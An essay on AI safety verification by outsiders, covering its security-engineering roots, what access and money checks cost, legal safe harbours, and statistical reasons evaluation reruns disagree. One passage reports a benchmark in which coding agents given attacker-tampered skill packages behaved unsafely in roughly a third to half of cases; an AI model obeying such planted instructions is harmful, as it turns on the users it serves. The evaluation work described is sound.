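# Favouring AI safety mechanisms that many independent parties can verify cheaply

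## The principle, its origins and the argument for it

AI companies publish claims about the safety of their systems, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how reliably the company's software detects misuse. Outsiders can seldom tell whether these claims are true. One response is the design principle that developers should favour ways of producing or measuring safety that many independent parties can check cheaply, even where something more elaborate might protect better. The rival view is that serious checking of AI requires a few expert auditors with deep access to the company, and that cheap checks by outsiders are mostly superficial. The principle comes from computer security, and people have argued about versions of it since the nineteenth century.

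### What a stranger would need

Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, and a stranger with a laptop, some programming skill and a small budget wants to check this. The stranger needs the requests, because the same model will score higher on crude requests than on carefully disguised ones. The stranger also needs the rule for counting refusals, including whether a model has refused if it declines, apologises and then gives half the information requested. Lastly, the stranger needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, with what settings and hidden instructions, and how many times the developer put each request to it.

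Real claims of this kind come with some of that information. Anthropic reported in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that broke the company's usage policy. The figure was 98.45% in the model's standard mode and 99.06% in a mode with extended reasoning. Anthropic also disclosed that the tests were only in English and that each consisted of one request and one reply. A reader can confirm that the overall figure is the midpoint of the other two. To check more than that, the reader would need Anthropic's grading rule and the same version of the prompts, since the company had added policy areas and updated some prompts after testing the previous model.

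"Safety mechanism" is a general term that covers safeguards, evaluations and monitors. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm. In the 94% claim, the safeguard is whatever makes the model refuse, whether training or a filter placed in front of it. The test that produced the number is an evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do so that people can judge its safety. The developer may also run a monitor, a tool that checks the model in use for signs of harm or misuse, for instance by flagging users who have talked their way past a refusal. The 94% figure doesn't measure how well the monitor works.

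The argument depends on two properties of a safety mechanism, its strength and its checkability. Strength is how much harm the mechanism prevents when it works as described or, for an evaluation, how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Checkability is how little access, computing, skill and time a checker needs to test a claim about the mechanism. A checker is any party other than the developer. A mechanism can have one property without the other. The 94% figure, for example, might be trivial to confirm and still mean very little, because the requests were easy.

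A stranger can also check the result in more than one way. Reproducing it means running the test again with the developer's own requests, grading rule and settings, and getting 94% within the stated error. Replicating it means writing a fresh set of harmful requests and reaching the same conclusion. Reproduction catches arithmetic slips and invented results, but it repeats any flaw in the original requests. Replication can expose such a flaw, but if the results differ, people will argue about which side built the worse test.

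Verifying the claim means establishing whether it is true, by either of these routes or another, such as a mathematical proof or an inspection of the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verify" in much the same way. An audit is an examination by an appointed party with agreed access, often in confidence. The auditor may see things that a stranger never will, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's account of them.

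How much an auditor or a member of the public can see depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send it queries and read the replies. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluations today have only black-box access.

### From ciphers to AI claims

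Accounts of the principle usually start with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) treats this as an early statement of what became the consensus among security researchers. Kerckhoffs was thinking about capture, since armies lose equipment and a cipher that works only while its design is secret fails the first time the enemy gets hold of it. The idea that friendly outsiders might examine the design and find its mistakes came later.

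The principle is explicit in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. It lists eight design principles for systems that keep information from unauthorised users, and two of them bear directly on checkability. One of the two, "open design", is that the design should not be secret. Only the keys or passwords should be secret, because they are easier to protect. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves whether it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret anyway.

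Their principle of "economy of mechanism" was to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Simplicity is good engineering advice for almost anything, but they thought protection especially needed it because ordinary users do not try to break in. A mistake that allows unauthorised access can therefore go unnoticed through years of normal use. Finding it requires line-by-line inspection, which only succeeds on something small. Similarly, most customers of the model that refuses 94% of harmful requests never send a harmful request, so their satisfaction is no evidence about the refusals.

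Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that people used to military security often accepted that a mechanism should not rely on an attacker's ignorance, but still wanted its design kept secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and especially raises the risk of getting caught. The principles have nonetheless lasted. Levchenko (2017) reprinted the original page of the 1975 paper in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course in computer security.

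The principle fits AI imperfectly in two ways. A cipher's designer can publish everything except the key, but a model's tendency to refuse has no obvious key, and a full account of how the safeguard works might help people get around it. Nobody can inspect a large neural network line by line either, because it consists of billions of numbers rather than readable instructions. A developer can still keep the apparatus around the model small and simple: the test, the scoring script and the rules of a filter.

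The idea reached AI policy in April 2020 with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a long report that grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. AI companies had by then published many ethics principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies followed them. The report called on developers to make verifiable claims instead, which it defined as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear. It drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety.

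By their definition, the claim "our model refuses 94% of harmful requests" is verifiable once someone has defined "refuses" and "harmful". "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which is close to one of the sample claims in their appendix, is too vague to qualify as it stands. They thought vagueness was perhaps the most serious obstacle to checking claims, alongside the complexity of the systems and the speed of the field. They gave three reasons for wanting claims that can be checked: people whom AI may harm deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them, the public can demand higher standards once it can see who meets them, and developers who cannot verify each other's conduct may race to cut corners.

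Most of their ten recommendations concern the means of checking developers' claims. The first was to study how to organise and pay for third-party audits. Another was to pay bounties to people who find bias or safety flaws, to attract broad scrutiny. The last was that governments should fund computing power for academics so that they could verify what industry claims. They noted that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a checker may not need anything like the developer's resources, but may have to run the model very many times. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that verification would not be enough without bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

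In September 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay calling for what he termed full-stack openness and verifiability in the technology people depend on, down to the hardware. Openness and verifiability are separate demands, as Buterin made clearer in a January 2026 post under the name vitalik.eth. He described a protocol that looks ideal on paper, with hundreds of thousands of computers all checking everything, but that consists of "hundreds of thousands of lines of code and five forms of PhD-level cryptography". Its users still have to trust the small class of experts who understand it. BeInCrypto (2026) reported that Buterin proposed simplifying the protocol by clearing out old code and cutting dependencies. His proposal applies Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism to a system that was already completely open.

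So a developer can publish everything about a model without giving outsiders a way to verify it. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, run it and test what it refuses, but they cannot tell from the weights why it refuses or when it will stop. A developer can also keep a model secret and still supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could in principle let a stranger confirm that a particular hidden model produced the answers behind the 94%, but someone would still have to judge whether the requests were any good.

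### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for favouring cheaply checkable mechanisms runs as follows.

1. A developer's word is not enough to show that a safety mechanism works.
2. More independent checkers find more errors.
3. How many people check depends on what checking costs them.
4. The strength given up for the sake of checkability is worth less than what the checking gains.

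If all of these hold, developers should prefer the mechanism that outsiders can check cheaply.

Hardly anyone in the debate defends taking developers at their word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. Advocates of expert auditing also reject relying on developers' word. Miles Brundage, the first-named author of the 2020 report and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he wrote that it makes no sense for companies to check their own work, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an unusually dangerous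 one.

Experience in computer security supports the claim that more checkers find more errors, but there is less systematic evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Park and Park looked for rigorous studies of the case against secrecy and knew of none. They suggest this is partly because a researcher would have to know what would have happened to an open system if its makers had closed it. The claim also depends heavily on the checkers being independent, since a hundred people who rerun the same flawed test will agree with one another and find nothing.

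Park and Park now provide a formal argument linking the burden of checking a system to the number of people who check it. In their game, hackers choose which system to search for flaws, or stay out. Good hackers report what they find so that someone can fix it. Bad hackers exploit or sell it, and tend to gain more. Searching a closed system carries a burden that searching an open one does not. This burden can include legal risk as well as effort, since Park and Park count a promise not to sue good-faith researchers as part of being open. When several hackers search the same system, hacker *i* finds the flaw first with probability *w*(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *w*(*s*ⱼ), where *s* is skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Skill has the same distribution among good and bad hackers, so any difference in outcome comes from the rewards.

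Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw is worth $1,000 to a good-faith researcher, in bounty and reputation, and $50,000 to a criminal, and that examining the closed system costs $5,000. The researcher would lose money even if certain to find the flaw, so he goes elsewhere. The criminal still pays to search, so secrecy has deterred only the researcher. Park and Park prove that, given enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would do better by choosing differently. The number of hackers need not be very large. If a system attracts five searchers on average, the chance that nobody searches it is below 0.7%.

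This supports the premise, but with two gaps. First, the proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine the open system for free, and Park and Park say that it does not carry over directly if everyone faces even a small cost. They expect open systems to be safer in that case too but have not proved it, and checks on AI systems often have a small cost. Second, the game is about finding holes before an attacker does. This describes people probing a model's refusals fairly well, but it fits less well when someone wants to confirm a developer's 94% figure, since they may have no rival and little to gain.

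Advocates of expert auditing accept only the first step of this argument. Brundage and colleagues hold that public transparency cannot by itself justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. If they are right, access and skill are scarce, and many outsiders with black-box access could all miss the same hidden problem. Making checks easier would then bring in more people without adding much knowledge, and a developer who weakened a safeguard so that outsiders could check it more easily would have made a bad trade.

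Simple arithmetic can show whether it is a bad trade. Let *s* be the share of harm that a safeguard prevents when it works as described, and *q* the probability that it does, given the checking it has had. If we assume that a safeguard that fails is worth nothing, a safeguard's value is *s* × *q*. Suppose an elaborate safeguard that few people can examine has *s* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.80, so its value is 0.76. A plainer one with *s* = 0.90 is worth more if outside checking raises its *q* above about 0.84, but one with *s* = 0.50 is worth less even if checking raises its *q* to 1. These numbers are made up, and in practice *q* is the harder value to estimate, because when few people can examine a mechanism, few can judge its reliability.

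The argument therefore supports preferring mechanisms that are easier to check, though other considerations can outweigh this preference. It matters most when two mechanisms are about equally strong and one is much easier to check. It is outweighed when the harder-to-check mechanism is much stronger, or when outsiders could check the weaker one only with information that would also help an attacker defeat it.

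## What a check costs an outsider

The third premise of the argument was that the number of people who check a claim depends on what checking requires of them. An outsider needs access to the model, computing, expertise and time, and must also accept some legal risk. Computing gets most of the attention because it is the only one of the five with a published price list, but it may well be the smallest obstacle to a simple test of refusals. Money cannot always overcome the other obstacles, since no outsider can buy the right to inspect a closed model's weights.

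### Access and time

Most outsiders are ordinary customers, who test the released product with its filters on and limits on how fast they can query it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes higher levels of access, based on what companies have given evaluators and what researchers have proposed. It separates access to the model from information about it, since an evaluator can have one without the other. The table below adapts this scheme.

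| Access | What the checker gets | Claims the checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; by special arrangement, a version without refusal training or with the filters off | How often the product refuses; whether known tricks get past it; with the special version, roughly what the model could do if it did not refuse |
| Documentation | Hidden instructions, settings, test methods, error rates of filters, summaries of training data | Whether the developer tested the same thing it sells; whether the model failed to answer because of an instruction or because it lacked the ability |
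| Partial internals (grey-box) | Probabilities of possible next words, some internal activity, the filters' verdicts, further training on the checker's own data | How likely a rare reply is; whether the model or a filter stopped a request; what the model does after someone retrains it |
| Full weights (white-box) | All internal activity, and the freedom to alter it | Whether the model has harmful abilities or habits that queries did not bring out |

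The labels are not standard. Brundage and colleagues use a separate category, "outside-the-box", for source code, logs, internal documents, custom retraining and model versions without refusal training. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" therefore needs to say what that included.

Customer access is enough to test a claim about how often the product refuses, but not a claim that the model could not help anyone build a weapon, because a refusal doesn't show what the model is capable of. Even the refusal rate can be awkward to measure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model, safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to older models for an answer. Programmers who use the paid interface have to set up this fallback themselves. An outsider who sends 500 biology requests could therefore end up measuring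 a mixture of models, in proportions that depend on the outsider's own settings.

Better access can also save computing. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. Someone who can only send queries needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who can see the probability of each successive word can estimate the rate for that exact reply from a single pass by multiplying the probabilities. Developers have a reason to withhold these probabilities, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

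Open weights give anyone the model access described in the bottom row of the table, but not the documentation. The checker also has to supply or rent the hardware.

Evaluators who get access to a model before release usually have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed. If the evaluation takes 20 days, though, the developer may change the model in the meantime. Outsiders who wait for the release have no deadline, but by then the model is already in use.

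### Two budgets at current prices

Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2.

An outsider could rerun a refusal test of 500 requests for $24, assuming each request is 300 tokens long and each reply, including any reasoning, is 1,000. The tested model would read 150,000 tokens for $1.20 and write 500,000 for $20. A cheaper model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, could then apply the grading rule. For each item, it would read the request, the reply and the rule (about 1,800 tokens) and write a 200-token verdict, adding $2.80 in total. Five passes would cost $120. Anthropic halves its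 prices for work submitted in batches, and OpenAI also lists half-price rates, so a checker who can wait might pay $60 for all five.

The least certain number in this budget is the length of the replies. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest on the same set of tests. An increase that large would raise the $20 in the example to $220. The setting might also change the refusal rate, so a developer who doesn't report it makes the claim harder to reproduce and the cost of checking it harder to predict. A student with a small grant could still afford $220.

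Agents are much more expensive to test. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, reading files or running programs, inside software called a scaffold. At each step the scaffold normally sends the model the entire history, so the checker pays for the same text repeatedly. Developers discount this repeated text heavily. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for it, and $10 per million for new text that it stores for reuse.

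Suppose an evaluation has 50 tasks and the checker runs each one eight times, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt uses 10 million tokens, of which 9.5 million are repeats, 400,000 are new and 100,000 are the model's output, the repeats cost $3.80, the new tokens $4.00 and the output $4.00. That is $11.80 per attempt, or $4,720 for all 400. Without the discount on repeated tokens, the total would be about $33,000.

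People outside the field have badly misjudged this cost. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* describes one commentator who estimated that a single 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost $12,500, because he or she priced every token as if the model had written it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later reported that runs of that length on other models cost about $85. The assumptions above would give $118.

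A checker could save money by stopping each attempt sooner, but a test run that way underestimates what the model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in tests from early 2026, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Under the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so AISI attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the tokens an agent needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At the rates above, a single attempt using a billion tokens would cost $1,180.

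An underfunded check will tend to support a developer's claim that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, because the agent runs out of tokens before completing the attack. One success, which may be cheap, is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it takes many long failed runs, and even those only show what the model could not do on that budget.

### What evaluators have paid

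The fullest public accounts of cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project to test agents in a standard way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts at tasks by agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks HAL's costs down by benchmark, in which a run is one agent attempting every task once.

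| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Testing one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in the study cost about $800 at the median. A small research group can afford that once, but may not be able to for every new model. Most of these tests were also run only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would have raised HAL's bill from $40,000 to $320,000. The same article puts the cost of one evaluation on PaperBench, in which agents try to recreate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, at about $9,500.

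These are capability tests, and prices have changed since, so they are only a rough guide to what a safety evaluation would cost. Still, they suggest that the $4,720 in the worked budget is realistic. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes stopping runs early by predicting their outcomes, gives similar figures for coding benchmarks: several hundred dollars for one pass of SWE-bench Verified, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version with images.

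Even with a model's weights, an outsider can still have to pay to check it. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the researchers ran eight shopping agents on their own machines but paid for one commercial model to play the customer and another to grade the results. These two cost $94 on average for every 160 trials.

Human baselines can cost more than any of this. To show that a model matches an expert, someone has to pay experts to do the same tasks. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from the evaluation group METR, includes 71 attempts by human experts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, 568 hours would cost nearly $57,000. At the same rate, having two experts separately attempt each of fifty week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours and cost $400,000. Outsiders who only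 want to reproduce the model's score can reuse the published baseline, but if they doubt the baseline, they have to pay for a new one.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of AI ability at between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the benchmark, while thorough evaluation of the newest models cost millions of dollars a year. Checking a claim about a new model is therefore expensive at first, and becomes cheap at about the time the claim stops mattering.

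### What open tools supply

Much of the software a checker needs is free. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a framework that builds an evaluation from a set of test items, a procedure for getting answers from the model and a scoring rule. It also supports Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made tests. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains an older evaluation harness that runs standard question sets on many different models. Some of its tests compare the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, so they work on open-weight models but not on a closed model that returns only text.

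Anthropic has released two tools for studying models' behaviour rather than exam-style knowledge. Petri, released in October 2025, uses one model to draw the model under test into long simulated situations and another to score the transcripts. Bloom, released that December, generates new scenarios from a description of a behaviour and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Both make replication less work because the checker doesn't have to write every test by hand. But a checker who keeps the default judge model also inherits its mistakes, and so should read a sample of the transcripts.

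None of these tools comes with the developer's private test items or settings, or with the money for queries. They also leave a good deal of engineering to the user. Before HAL, according to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. HAL cut the set-up to hours, and spreading the work over hundreds of rented machines cut the running time to hours as well. They also found that some scaffolds failed without any error message, which made the agents look worse than they were, and that an update to OpenAI's interface broke several others. Some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. A checker who doesn't know about this could accuse a developer of misreporting when both had measured correctly.

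If the first person to run a test publishes every request and reply, later checkers can regrade the replies without paying to run the model again. In the refusal example, regrading costs $2.80 instead of $24. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has built a common format for such records, with converters for logs from Inspect and EleutherAI's harness. Regrading can expose a bad grading rule or a miscount, but it can't show that the replies came from the model.

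### Testing on fewer items

The other way to save is to run only part of a test. If a model refuses a share *p* of all the requests and the checker tries a random sample of *n*, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), provided that *n* is a small part of the whole. For *p* = 0.94 and *n* = 100 this is 2.4 percentage points, so 95% of samples would land within about 4.7 points of the true rate. With 500 requests the margin shrinks to 2.1 points. Halving the error takes four times as many requests. With a hundred requests, a checker would catch a developer whose true rate was 75% rather than 94%, but could not tell 94% from 91%.

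Carefully chosen questions predict a model's full benchmark score better than a random sample of the same size. The usual method for choosing them, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Researchers use the results of many earlier models to estimate how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then pick a small set of informative questions, use a new model's answers to estimate its ability, and predict its score on the rest. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites the tinyBenchmarks project, which cut the 14,000 questions of the MMLU knowledge test to 100 with an error of about 2%. For a model that scores 70%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3.7 points on average.

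Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, and scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that pass it, so it is greatest when half of them pass. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranked the agents well. Across all the selection methods in the study, the best small subsets put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even for scaffolds not used to choose the tasks.

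Predicting the agents' actual scores went much worse than predicting their ranking. Ndzomga measured this with *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method no better than always guessing the average. The best subsets reached 0.90 when the new agent resembled the old ones, but only 0.65 for an unfamiliar scaffold and 0.54 when the study held out a random fifth of the agents. On Online Mind2Web, *R*² fell below zero for unfamiliar scaffolds, although the predicted ranking was still good.

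This is the opposite of what safety claims need. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful requests" is a claim about a score, not a rank, and so is a claim that a model falls below some danger threshold. The rule for picking tasks also works badly for refusal tests. If most models refuse most of the requests, few requests will fall between 30% and 70%, and the rule will discard nearly the whole test. Ndzomga had a similar problem with SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark with only four tasks in that range, and left it out of the main results. An outsider checking a refusal rate would probably do better to test a random sample of requests and report the margin of error.

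### The legal risk

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to break it, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action. Goldman's *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies with such terms. A paper by 23 authors originally proposed a legal "safe harbour" for this research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

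*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, covers a proposal for companies to commit voluntarily to protecting research done in good faith. A speaker said that less well-connected researchers feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they tested. Losing an account matters little to someone who runs one check as a hobby, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on it could lose years of work. Companies can give selected researchers explicit permission, but they are then choosing who checks them.

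In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with people who look for security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of its terms of service and to support researchers if a third party pursues them over authorised work. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it was meant to give AI researchers the freedom that security researchers gained from an earlier change in US Justice Department policy. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't authorise tests of that model.

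Auditors with a contract can negotiate their own protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the agreement include a safe harbour for evaluators who keep to agreed methods and limits, but acknowledges that this may make agreements slower and more expensive to reach. A large audit can absorb the lawyers' fees, but they would be out of all proportion to a $24 check, so cheap checking by outsiders without a contract depends on standing permission that nobody has to negotiate.

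### Can AI agents supply the expertise?

If an agent could set up the benchmark, repair the broken scaffold and run the analysis, an outsider would need much less skill. This is attractive on price, since 10 million tokens of an agent's work costs about $12 at the rates above, while a week of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000.

The most direct evidence comes from social science. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 published claims from fields such as economics and psychology that human teams had already tried to replicate on new data. Twenty claims had held up by criteria the human teams set in advance and 19 had not, so an agent that approved everything would be wrong about half the time. The agents extracted the details of each original study and searched the web for suitable new data. They then planned and ran the analysis on data the researchers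 supplied, so that a failed search would not affect the later stages, and judged whether the claim held up. Nguyen and colleagues graded the work at 3,128 checkpoints against the human teams' records.

The agents were good at designing and running the analyses but poor at finding new data. When they translated the original code from languages such as R into Python, fewer runs crashed, but the translation could lose information and produce incorrect results. An outsider who used an agent because they lacked the expertise would probably miss these errors, which an expert might catch.

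Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3, all more than a year old by December 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work by agents, against 52.6% for Fable 5.1. Current agents are very likely better at replication too, but a different benchmark doesn't measure how much better.

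Checking an AI safety claim is in some ways easier than replicating an economics study. An agent can reproduce a refusal rate without finding any new data. Replicating it takes new harmful requests, which models can write, and Bloom already automates this for many behaviours. But an agent with its own safeguards may decline to write the most harmful requests, which matter most. The check is also less independent if the agent comes from the developer whose claim it is checking. For now, agents look most useful for the engineering that used to take a week, with a person still choosing the test and reading some of the transcripts.

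## Why repeated runs of the same evaluation disagree

Suppose an outsider with the access and money to rerun the refusal test gets 91% where the developer reported 94%. The developer may have exaggerated, but two honest runs can also differ by this much, because models answer partly at random and a rerun seldom matches the original in every detail. More data reduces the random variation but not the effect of different instructions or grading, so the outsider needs to work out what is causing the gap.

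### How far apart chance can put two runs

Suppose the developer drew 200 harmful requests at random from a large pool, and the model refused 94% of them. The standard error is then 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±3.3 points. An outsider who draws another 200 requests from the same pool has the same margin. The two errors are independent, so the margin on the difference between the runs is √2 times as large, or about 4.7 points. If the outsider's result is 91%, the 3-point difference is well within that margin.

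To narrow that margin to 2 points, each side needs *n* = 2 × 1.96² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,080 requests. At the prices worked out earlier, running that many costs around $52. It is harder to write 1,080 harmful requests that differ enough to count as separate evidence. If the original 200 are really 20 ideas with ten phrasings each, the results for phrasings of the same idea will tend to match. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of phrasings per idea and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the margin of ±3.3 points grows to ±6.3. Evan Miller of Anthropic found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that this kind of correction more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

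If an outsider reuses the developer's 200 requests, the two runs can still disagree because of the model's randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the model can refuse a request the first time and answer it the second. Suppose the model always refuses 180 of the requests, never refuses 4, and refuses each of the other 16 half the time. The average refusal rate is still 94%, and 95% of pairs of runs will differ by no more than about 2.8 percentage points.

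Running each request hundreds of times would remove nearly all of that difference, making the result much easier to reproduce. But it would only narrow the margin of error for the whole pool from ±3.3 points to ±2.6, because the 200 requests are still a small sample of what people might ask.

Benchmark developers often leave readers to work out the uncertainty in the results themselves. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

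One careful test found agents fairly stable overall across repeated runs, although they might be expected to vary more than chatbots because they take many steps and a different choice at any step can change the outcome. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks along with "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files, that an attacker had tampered with. For each of 155 cases, they wrote a small program that checks what the agent did for evidence of the unsafe behaviour. They ran 60 of the cases three times with the same agent, OpenAI's Codex using GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

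Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but its observed size is plausible. A fresh random sample of 60 cases would have a standard error of 6.4 points, and reusing the same cases should give a smaller one. Results for individual types of risk were less stable. On ten cases about corrupted outputs and leaked data, the attack succeeded twice in the first run and six times in each of the others, so a breakdown based on a single run could have shown either 20% or 60%. Jin and colleagues sensibly advise against using the results to rank their finest categories, which have two cases each.

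### Wording, software and graders

The most detailed recent evidence on differences in set-up comes from *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, an audit by Barrios and Barrios (2026) of six benchmarks for models that read images. In these benchmarks, the danger usually depends on the situation. For example, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless from someone above a rail yard and dangerous from someone standing on the track. Barrios and Barrios ran 14 open-weight models, all small enough for a single graphics chip, and recorded the probability each gave to the answers "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". They wrote down their predictions before each analysis and published the ones that failed.

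One failed prediction was that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning would move a model's score by at most 0.03. The score is how often the model rated a random unsafe scene as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Across the original instruction and three rewordings, the score of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, ranged from 0.800 to 0.859. Reversing the order of two examples that showed the model how to format its answer lowered its score to 0.813. The same reversal lowered the score of another model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, by only 0.006, so a checker can't apply a standard correction for a changed prompt.

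The software around a model can matter more. Jin and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in two coding agents. Attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases in Codex and 33.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code, a gap far larger than chance would explain. With another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 33.5% and 34.2%. A claim about how well GLM-5.1 resists these attacks therefore means little unless it names the coding agent. Testing only MiniMax-M2.7 would not have revealed how large the effect is for GLM-5.1.

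Someone then has to decide which answers count as failures. Barrios and Barrios collected 600 free-form answers from two models and asked three AI judges whether each answer refused or warned of any danger. Using the same definition, Claude Opus 5.5 found a warning in 26% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 37% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49%. A rerun that changed only the judge could nearly double or nearly halve the result.

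Two people labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and they agreed on 98.9% of those they both labelled. Their labels matched GPT-6.1 Sol's about 97% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's about 86%. So the question had a fairly clear answer, and the judges differed in how accurately they answered it. A hundred human labels are cheap compared with most of the costs described earlier, and a checker can use them to settle disagreements between graders.

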